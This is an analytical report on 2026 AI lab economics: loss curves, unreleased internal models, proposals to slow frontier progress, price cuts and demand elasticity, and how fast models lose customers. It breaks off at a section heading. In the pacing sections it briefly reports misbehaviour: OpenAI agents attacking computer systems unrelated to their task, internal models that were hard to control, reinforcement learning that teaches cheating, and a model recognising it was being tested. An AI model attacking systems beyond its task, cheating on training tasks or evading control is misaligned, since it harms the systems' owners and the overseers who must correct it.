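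Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Its losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because each lab used its own text, but the shapes of the curves can. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, a fall of about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2 reached 0.237 in November, which is only a slightly faster pace. The pace doubled only in Anthropic's unreleased models, the latest of which is at 0.225, so customers could not have seen the acceleration.

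### What pretraining loss misses

Labs measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it misses whatever a model gains there. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this the main objection to using loss as a yardstick. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, uses OpenAI's own numbers, scored on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
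|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and the model with the lowest loss ranked third in capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

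The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changed pace at the same point, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Three METR researchers suggest in a note that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that gains in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. If the researchers are right, the steady rise in the ECI came first from better use of long reasoning, in 2024 and 2025, and then from better pretraining, in 2026. The slope of the loss curve would then be poor evidence of whether capability progress is slowing or accelerating.

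### Finished work

Indexes of exam and coding scores only indirectly measure the work customers pay for. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

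Those two September models also prompted talk of a slowdown. On the log-odds scale that Gundlach and colleagues use, the rise from 2.5% to 21% was 2.3 units and took eleven months. The rise from 21% to 41.3% was another 1.0 units and took about two months. Some of that second rise probably came from spending more, since Fable 5.2 costs over twice as much per task as Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. It is still progress at the frontier, because nobody could buy that performance in September at any price.

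A failure rate of nearly 60% leaves much room for improvement. In November, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees. This shows that models still have far to go, but a single measurement can't show whether they are improving more slowly.

### How labs divide their compute

Even if the frontier did not slow, labs might have shifted effort towards cutting cost, and the effects on capability might not have appeared yet. The best evidence would be a breakdown of how each lab uses its chips, but no lab publishes one. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. Only a minority of the $5 billion went on final training runs for models it released, and most of the rest went on experiments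 and models it never released.

Newer estimates give only total spending, without separating research from serving. Between July and September 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. Epoch AI puts the growth at 4× a year, against 3× for OpenAI. At that rate, Anthropic would spend less on research than a year ago only if research's share of the budget fell to less than a quarter of what it was. If the share fell from 60% to 30% while the budget quadrupled, for example, research spending would still double. A shift in shares towards serving is plausible, given how much more customers use the models, but an outright cut in research spending is implausible.

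The size of a final training run cannot replace the missing breakdown. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explains that algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute is now a less informative measure of a model than its loss. He adds that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A small training run can therefore follow a very expensive search for better methods, and someone who saw only the run would conclude, as many did with GPT-5, that the lab had stopped trying.

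Work on cost and work on capability are often the same work, though the premise also assumes that they compete for resources. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. A lab can use these gains, like savings on inference, to lower its costs or to build a better model. The same is true of faster training code. In a standard test, Anthropic has each new Claude model speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

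### Rival explanations

Several things other than a change of aim could have produced the cheap releases of 2026, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Records and loss curves flatten, and in-house models are little better than public ones |
| Scarce serving capacity | Labs ration or price up their largest models until new chips arrive |
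| A range that needs cheap tiers | Cheap models follow each flagship and share its training, and flagships keep coming |
| Stronger models held back as unsafe | The gap between in-house and public models widens |
| Deliberate pacing | Gains slow after labs commit to it, in-house as well as in public |

Capability gains have not slowed. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not yet seen any capability curve bend. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but its loss curves, OpenAI's loss curves and Epoch AI's index (ECI) support it. Returns to compute, however, have been diminishing for years. The ECI has risen a steady 14 points a year while compute budgets have tripled or quadrupled annually, so each point takes far more compute than the last. That was equally true in 2024 and 2025, so it can't explain a change in 2026.

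A very large model needs so much memory that it must run on many chips with fast links between them. Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, argues that this limits the size of the flagship a lab can offer to all its users. Google and Anthropic have access to large numbers of Google's own chips, while OpenAI depends on NVIDIA's racks. Nesov expects OpenAI to reach its rivals' 2026–2027 position only around 2029. Labs don't publish model sizes, so outsiders can't check this directly. The November price cuts to Fable and Astra are slight evidence against a severe shortage, because a lab that couldn't serve its largest model to everyone would have little reason to make it more popular.

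The release record best fits the explanation that labs need cheap tiers. GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed Astra within weeks, and in November OpenAI released a new Astra and a new Sol together. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's essay, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 all went into post-training in the same batch. Anthropic then released them one at a time between September and November. Three of the four look like cost-cutting, but all four came from one research effort, and the most capable was released last. If work on cheap models had displaced work on flagships, flagship releases should have stopped or been delayed, but they came at least as often as before.

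### Stronger models that labs have not released

Anthropic's December charts include three models that it uses only internally. The most capable has the lowest loss, and Kaplan confirms that it is the strongest model Anthropic runs in-house. These are the scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI next to those of the best model it had released, by the month on the chart:

| Month in 2026 | Best released | In-house | Gap in score | Gap in loss |
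|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 175.8 | 1.2 | 0.010 |
| September | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 181.8 | 4.4 | 0.012 |
| November | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 186.3 | 6.9 | 0.012 |

The capability gap between Anthropic's in-house and released models has widened. This could mean that Anthropic is holding stronger models back, but the gap would also widen if every model took two months to reach the market and progress sped up. How long released models take to match in-house ones is better evidence. Opus 5.5 surpassed the August in-house model within about a month, but by early December no Claude model on sale had matched the one from September. OpenAI's unreleased November model also has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic has no index score for the November model.

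Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some of these models have been hard to control in tests. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither company has named a model it held back for this reason, so safety is a plausible but unproven cause of the longer delay.

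METR had privileged access to Anthropic in October, but it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with most of the informative evidence removed. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up competitors. Still, the in-house scores Anthropic has now published are enough to rule out the possibility that the cheap models released in September were the best the labs could do.

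### Pacing the frontier

Some labs now say they want to go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in September for companies to improve capabilities more slowly. Amodei gives two reasons: AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei proposes outside evaluators inside each lab, with access like an employee's, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

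The essay appeared in the same month as the price cuts, and a columnist connected the two. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests in the subheading that spending billions on a race for the most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch". Business and safety motives can coexist and lead to the same public statements, so what a company gives up is better evidence of its motives than what it says. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and wrote that the company had previously "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees in part, replying that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and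 sometimes does not.

Both motives could make future capability gains smaller, but neither explains the September releases, which Anthropic and OpenAI must have prepared well before. A six-week delay will also be hard to see from outside. At 14 ECI points a year, it amounts to about 1.6 points, less than the margin of error on a single model's score. Anthropic's compute spending over the next few quarters would be a better test of whether it is backing away from the race, because developing models more slowly should eventually cost less.

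A formal limit would have larger effects. Pachocki proposes that labs agree not to train models below a given pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but list ways around it. For example, a capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability. They also warn that labs would keep finding better methods and build up a stock of unused progress.

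Kaplan objects that labs could easily worsen loss on purpose, because customers don't pay for it. Kaplan also argues that a cap would push labs towards smaller, cheaper pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, and considers that route more dangerous because flaws in the practice tasks can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehaviour scores fell as pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The evidence is preliminary, and Fable 5.2 scored highest for recognising that it was being tested. Kaplan would add capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research.

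Under either version of a cap, a lab barred from lowering its loss further could still use better methods to reach the permitted loss with a smaller model, which costs less to run. Labs would then use the stock of unused progress that Larsen and colleagues worry about to lower prices. Of all the explanations, a binding limit on pretraining is the most likely to produce a real move from capability to cost, but no lab had adopted one as of early December 2026.

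## Price cuts, demand and profit margins

Labs cut prices through 2026 while their research spending, as far as outsiders can tell, kept growing. They can keep doing both only if customers buy enough more at the lower prices or investors make up the difference.

### Efficiency, thinner margins and subsidy

A lab's gross margin is the share of the price that remains after it pays the serving cost:

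gross margin = (price − serving cost) ÷ price

Cheaper serving, a thinner margin and a subsidy can all produce the same price cut. In this hypothetical table, prices and costs are per million tokens:

| Cause | Price | Serving cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper serving | $10 → $5 | $4 → $2 | 60% → 60% |
| Thinner margin | $10 → $5 | $4 → $4 | 60% → 20% |
| Subsidy | $10 → $5 | $6 → $6 | 40% → −20% |

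In the subsidy case, the lab loses $1 on every million tokens, and its investors cover the loss. But a lab can also profit on every token and still lose money overall, because it has to pay for research and training. An operating loss alone therefore doesn't show that investors are subsidizing customers' tokens.

The best evidence of whether a price cut reflects efficiency savings would be the gross margin on a single model before and after the cut, but no lab publishes that. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that they were passing efficiency savings on to customers. This may be true, but a lab selling at a loss would have good reason to say the same.

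The prices of open-weight models allow an indirect check on closed models' profit margins. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. Competition between hosts should keep an open model's price close to its serving cost. If a closed model cost as much to serve as an open one with the same score, its gross margin would therefore be about 87%. The true figure is probably lower, since closed models may be larger, or better in ways that benchmarks miss. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the median gross margin in its data at 73%.

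With a margin of 73%, a lab could halve its price without any efficiency gain and still keep a margin of 46%. A 50% cut like OpenAI's in September is therefore weak evidence that serving got cheaper. The 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna is harder to explain by margin alone, because unless Luna's margin at launch was at least 80%, OpenAI either lowered its serving costs within five weeks or began selling the model at a loss.

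According to Zhang and colleagues, Google and DeepSeek launched Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash at promotional prices, then raised the prices once customers had adopted the models. This suggests the low prices were an investment in winning customers. OpenAI has called its GPT-6 prices permanent, which is more consistent with lower costs, though it could still change them.

Du tried to date when competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices, and chose May 2024. Du's test can detect a change in a price trend but can't identify the cause. Better chips reaching many providers at once could produce the same change.

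Thin margins are a serious problem when prices keep falling faster than costs. *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (2026) models a mobile network operator that uses spare chip capacity to run language models. If token prices fall exactly as fast as efficiency improves, weekly revenue climbs to about $8,750 and stays there. If prices fall twice as fast, revenue is close to zero by the end of the simulation. For example, if a chip's token output doubles each year, its revenue stays the same when the price per token halves each year. If the price instead falls to a quarter each year, the chip's revenue halves each year while its electricity bill stays about the same.

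### How much more customers have to buy

Revenue is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens sold. After a 50% price cut, revenue stays the same only if use doubles. Use has to rise fivefold after an 80% cut and tenfold after a 90% cut.

Gross profit also depends on the cost of serving the added use. The $10 model above earns $6 per million tokens after a serving cost of $4. At a price of $5 it earns $1, so use must rise sixfold to bring in the same profit. If the serving cost also halves, to $2, the model earns $3 and use only has to double. If the serving cost is $5 or more, no amount of extra use can restore the profit.

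Economists measure customers' response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. If the elasticity is constant:

new use ÷ old use = (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

At an elasticity of −1, halving the price exactly doubles use. The next table applies the formula to a 50% price cut, for a lab that starts with revenue of $100 and a gross margin of 60%:

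| Elasticity | Use | Revenue | Gross profit if serving cost also halves | Gross profit if serving cost stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 1.6× | $81 | $49 | $16 |
| −1 | 2× | $100 | $60 | $20 |
| −1.1 | 2.1× | $107 | $64 | $21 |
| −2 | 4× | $200 | $120 | $40 |

If the serving cost stayed the same, the elasticity would have to be about −2.6 to bring gross profit back to its original $60.

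One lab's elasticity is also larger than the whole market's, because a lab that cuts prices alone takes customers from its rivals. Suppose the elasticity is −2 for a single lab and −0.7 for the market. A lab that halves its price alone doubles its revenue. If every lab halves its price, no lab takes customers from another, and each lab's revenue falls by 19%.

### Jevons's paradox

Jevons's paradox occurs when total use of a resource rises even though each task needs less of it. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption. Mills describes it as the principle that consumption rises when technology lowers the cost of a resource, but that is too loose, since people buy more of most things when they get cheaper.

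For AI, the resource is computing power. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed per token and the price halves with it. If customers then buy 1.6 times as many tokens, total computing use falls to 80% of its previous level, but if they buy four times as many, it doubles. According to Demirer and colleagues, in a competitive market where price equals cost, the paradox occurs when the elasticity is more negative than −1.

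The paradox benefits chipmakers more than labs. If customers need more computing power, chipmakers can sell more chips, but labs may still earn less on each token than before.

### Measured responses to price

Demirer and colleagues studied how firms use models on OpenRouter and on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Their elasticity estimates come only from OpenRouter, where several companies host the same open-weight model at different prices. They compared how many tokens each host sold per day, after allowing for its speed, delay before answering and the length of text it accepts. This avoids a problem with comparing different models, where better ones tend to have both higher prices and more customers.

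| What the comparison holds constant | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| Date | −0.55 |
| Date and model | −1.08 |
| Each model on each date, and each host's usual sales of that model | −1.11 |

The last estimate is the most reliable, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to −1.5. It also measures competition between hosts, so it overstates how much the whole market responds to lower prices. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 tokens, and one of them cuts its price by 10% and sells 111. If 8 of the extra 11 tokens came from the other host, the market grew only from 200 to 203, while the average price fell about 5%. The elasticity is about −1.1 for the host that cut its price and about −0.3 for the market. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so customers' decisions explain only part of the measured response.

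Demirer and colleagues conclude that Jevons's paradox is unlikely in the short run. They say the effect could be larger over several years, because firms take time to decide whether and how to use language models.

Their case studies of new releases give some support for that possibility. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one, so the new model mostly replaced the old one. The same month, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not a frontier model. Use of the other leading models hardly changed and total use rose. Cheap models may therefore bring in work that nobody would have paid to do with a more expensive model. These comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of each release and have no control group.

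*State of AI* (2026), written with OpenRouter, examines 100 trillion tokens and similarly finds that overall demand responds little to price, but that some very cheap models attracted so much new use that total consumption rose sharply. Hobbyists and developers switch to cheaper models readily, while businesses with critical tasks keep paying for better ones.

Zhang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of −0.7 for the median model version on OpenRouter, by comparing versions after allowing for capability, speed and other features. This is probably too weak, because it implies that a lab that raised its price by 10% would lose only 6 or 7% of its use. Its revenue would rise and its serving costs would fall, so every lab should have raised its prices already. When the researchers track use after a version's own price changes, they find a coefficient of −0.87, with an interval from −0.36 to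 −1.49. They also infer values between −1.4 and −1.9 from profit margins, assuming that labs set the most profitable price. All of these estimates measure how buyers choose between versions, so the response of the whole market is probably weaker.

Even a generous estimate of the price response explains little of the growth in use. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given quality fell 71% a year. At an elasticity of −1.1, that would increase use about fourfold a year, but the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter grew about 35-fold a year, from 12 billion a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Most of the growth must have come from other changes, such as better models, agents that reread long histories and firms trying AI for the first time. Some of these changes also depend on low prices. An agent that rereads its history a hundred times would have been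 too expensive for most work at 2024 prices, and a day-to-day comparison of hosts can't detect this effect.

### How quickly models lose their customers

Zhang and colleagues studied how fast a trained model loses value. A model's parameters give the same answers years later, so any loss of value must come from competition. They reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter from archived web pages and recent official data, covering 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They estimated each version's revenue by multiplying tokens sold by list price, then calculated its share of the platform's paid revenue.

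They also built several price indexes from these data:

| Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Price at constant quality (hedonic, weighted by tokens) | −71% |
| Average price paid per token | −17% |
| Prices of versions already on sale, equally weighted | −14% |
| Prices of versions already on sale, weighted by tokens | +11% |

Buyers therefore took most of the improvement as better models and only a little of it as lower prices. If the price of quality had stayed the same, the average token bought at the end of a year would have cost 2.9 times as much as the average token bought a year earlier (0.83 ÷ 0.29). Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, when the average price of input tokens stayed near $1 per million while the models customers used got better. They could not see discounts for cached tokens, so buyers may have paid somewhat less.

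Developers rarely cut the price of a version already on sale. Prices of closed models changed in only 4.8% of the months that Zhang and colleagues observed. Instead, older versions lost their customers to newer ones. The median frontier version's share of revenue began to fall steeply four weeks after launch, once customers had had time to adopt it. The share fell by half in the next 12 weeks and by three quarters within 20 weeks, and after a year about 4% of it remained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of revenue on the platform in early 2025. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, although Anthropic never changed its price.

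Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers substitute one of its versions for another. Price changes on older versions accounted for almost none of the loss.

The researchers explain the speed of the decline with a formula:

yearly fall in log share = θ × (1 − s) × g

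Here, s is the version's share of the market, g is how much rivals' capability grows each year, and θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability. θ is estimated at 2.74, so a version one standard deviation more capable than another at the same price has about 15 times its share. Rivals improved by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a typical frontier version had a share of 1.6%. With these values, the formula gives a fall in log share of 2.78 over a year, or a 94% loss of share. The directly measured loss to other products was 2.56 in log share, or 92%.

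The decline was fastest in programming, where a frontier version lost half its share in nine weeks. The same loss took about seven months in role-play. There was no measurable decline in translation, apparently because customers there gain little from a slightly better model.

A version can lose share without losing revenue. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median surviving version earned only 8% less in dollars at the end of that year. But OpenRouter grew faster than the large labs. If it had grown only as fast as they did, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78%.

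These rates come from buyers who can switch models by changing one line of code. OpenRouter's data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which switch more slowly. The data also exclude ChatGPT and the labs' other consumer apps, where the lab usually replaces the default model as soon as a new one comes out. They end in October 2026, so they barely cover that September's price cuts.

### The time left to recover training costs

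If a model loses most of its customers within months, its maker has only those months to earn back its training costs. Zhang and colleagues estimate a version's lifetime revenue as a multiple of its annualised revenue four weeks after launch. They add up the revenue from each later week, assuming it follows the median decline, allow for growth in the whole market, and discount future revenue at 10% a year.

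The last two columns below apply their multiples to a hypothetical $500 million training run and show the annualised revenue the model must reach within about a month to repay its cost.

| Growth of market revenue per year | Lifetime revenue, in years of early revenue | Needed at a 60% gross margin | Needed at a 30% gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $2.1 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2.7× | 0.53 | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
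| 4.5× | 0.65 | $1.3 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 12.6× | 1.20 | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |

The middle two rows are the most realistic, since they roughly match the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Even in those rows, the model has to earn revenue very quickly. A price war that halves the gross margin doubles the revenue needed to recover the model's cost, and the lab can't take longer to recover it because competitors keep releasing better models.

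This arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because labs don't start from nothing each time. They often build several versions from one pretrained model, and they carry data, methods and skills into the next generation. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading lab's advantage in capability shrinks at a rate of about 40 to 50% a year after it releases a new model, far slower than the 96% for a single version. A lab can therefore recover its spending over a series of models, but it would lose its position quickly if it stopped releasing them.

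How much this helps depends on how labs split their spending between single model versions and knowledge they can reuse, and labs do not disclose that split. Zhang and colleagues tried different splits on the 2025 finances of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under every split, revenue left after inference costs was less than the year's loss in the value of the models, except for OpenAI when the cost of serving people who don't pay was excluded. If the models lost value at the slower rates that US statisticians use for software, both companies would show a surplus. Whether the labs covered their costs in 2025 therefore depends heavily on how long a model is assumed to last, and the sales data are more consistent with a short life.

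### OpenAI's and Anthropic's results

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. It attributes the growth to new models, a focus on agents and "aggressive price cuts", while The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes it to newer models and enterprise products. OpenAI cut GPT-5.6's prices in the same quarter, but nothing published separates the effect of price from the effect of better models.

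OpenAI still made a large loss that quarter. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Wall Street Journal's reporting, gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion. As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150% to 109%. The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares. With that included, the loss was $13.5 billion.

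Between the two quarters, OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and its costs, excluding stock-based compensation, rose by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. The extra spending includes research, training and marketing as well as serving, so these figures don't show that OpenAI sells tokens below cost.

OpenAI's annualised revenue stopped growing after September. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that it was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed a disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 and customers who had not increased their spending. OpenAI calculates the figure from subscriptions plus a projection of recent usage, so it is closer to a forecast than to a year's sales.

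GPT-6 Sol and Luna went on sale just before those two flat months, at half the promotional price of their predecessors. If all of OpenAI's revenue had come from those models, flat revenue after a 50% cut would mean use had doubled, an elasticity of −1. But about half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, many of whom pay a monthly subscription, and customers could also have switched to or from other models. The flat revenue is evidence against a large jump in spending after the cuts, but it isn't enough to calculate an elasticity.

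Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to about $17 billion, after growing more than 140% in the second. That puts revenue at about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and at most $4.8 billion in the first, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Opus 5.5 went on sale only eight days before the third quarter ended, so its lower price had little effect on these figures.

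OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are hard to compare because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026). Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave an annualised revenue figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month before. According to Axios, the higher figure had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's revenue was therefore closer to Anthropic's than the published numbers suggest.

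### Two readings of the price war

Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war is reducing the labs' "ability to profit". Businesses are moving to cheaper models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, while the labs are also cutting the prices of their most expensive ones. Kharazian thinks optimistic investors were wrong to assume that better models will sell for higher prices, since technology doesn't normally develop that way.

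Mills reports the opposite view, that extra use will more than make up for lower prices. Citadel Securities told clients that cheaper tokens are increasing use and that total AI spending is rising, which points to higher eventual profits for labs or for the companies that supply their computing power. Morgan Stanley expects competition from Chinese labs to increase demand for computing by bringing in customers who could not afford AI before. Both firms have a financial interest in investors' enthusiasm for AI, since Citadel Securities makes money by trading shares and Morgan Stanley earns fees from trading and share sales.

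Mills also cites a 172% rise in one week in the use of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, on OpenRouter. This doesn't show that total use rose, because the model is new and its customers may have switched from other models.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different companies' profits. Spending on computing power can rise while the labs' margins shrink, which would benefit chipmakers and cloud providers. The measured elasticities support Kharazian's view of the labs. With a market-wide elasticity between −1 and 0, a price cut that every lab matches lowers their combined revenue, unless cheaper tokens also lead customers to find new uses over several years. Zhang and colleagues estimate fast obsolescence, which would make it harder for labs to wait that long.

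Labs can wait for price cuts to bring in more use if investors keep funding them. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has delayed its public offering until 2027, and Landymore cites a Financial Times report that the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. A company that has trouble raising money has more reason to raise prices or cut research if its price cuts don't bring in enough extra use.

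Anthropic's financial statements, which it must publish regularly as a listed company, should soon provide better evidence. Its results for the last quarter of 2026 will be the first to cover a full quarter at the September prices. If its gross margin holds steady, the price cuts mostly reflected lower serving costs. If the margin falls sharply, the cuts came at the expense of Anthropic's profits. Company-wide results will still combine cheap and expensive models, so a change in which models customers buy could look like a change in cost.

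## How cheap capability changes competition between labs

A lab can charge a premium for a new ability only until a rival offers the same ability for less. Its profits therefore depend as much on how long its lead lasts as on the cost of serving the model.

### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). No model since has led for as long, though OpenAI's o1 came closest, with a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

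These figures count models rather than labs, so they record a change at the top even when a lab replaces its own flagship and stays in first place. Many of the changes are also tiny. The ECI usually rises 14 points a year, or about two points in seven weeks, and each score is uncertain by about three points. The news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place in June by a single point. Being first on the index for a few weeks is probably worth little by itself.

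Open-weight models put more pressure on prices because any company can host them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far they trail closed models. For each major open-weight release, it measures the time between the first day a commercially available closed model had scored as high and the day the open weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time.

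| Open-weight model | Lag on the day its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. Fable 5.2 led all models with 368.

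An open-weight model's lag is shortest on release day and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July and those of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 100 days later. If no better open-weight model came out in between, the lag rose from 95 days to 195 and then dropped to 64. In that case, a buyer over that period was on average nearly five months behind, while the release-day lags were about two and three months.

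Forecasts that the gap will close have done badly so far. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated the trend on one index to parity on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin, a founder of the inference company Doubleword, also averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks. That average had stayed flat at just under five months, and it was the better guide.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. In both estimates, the lag in months is shorter than the point gap implies, since 8 points take about seven months at 14 points a year. This is probably partly because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 until March, when a new one scores 157. An open-weight model that scores 151 in July counts as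 four months behind, although it is 6 points short, which is about five months of progress. Measuring the lag in months therefore makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than measuring it in points does.

Public benchmarks also make open models look stronger than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Tuning and leaked questions can raise a model's scores on public tests but not on private ones.

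In the SemiAnalysis report *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. The wait was 8.5 months for reasoning models. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after 6. They conclude that the wait halves with every era. The two agent waits are 56% and 71% of the wait for reasoning models, so "halves" overstates the drop, and there have been only three eras. By the time open models matched a leading closed model, the closed labs had released several newer ones, on average one every 51 days.

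### Low-cost rivals

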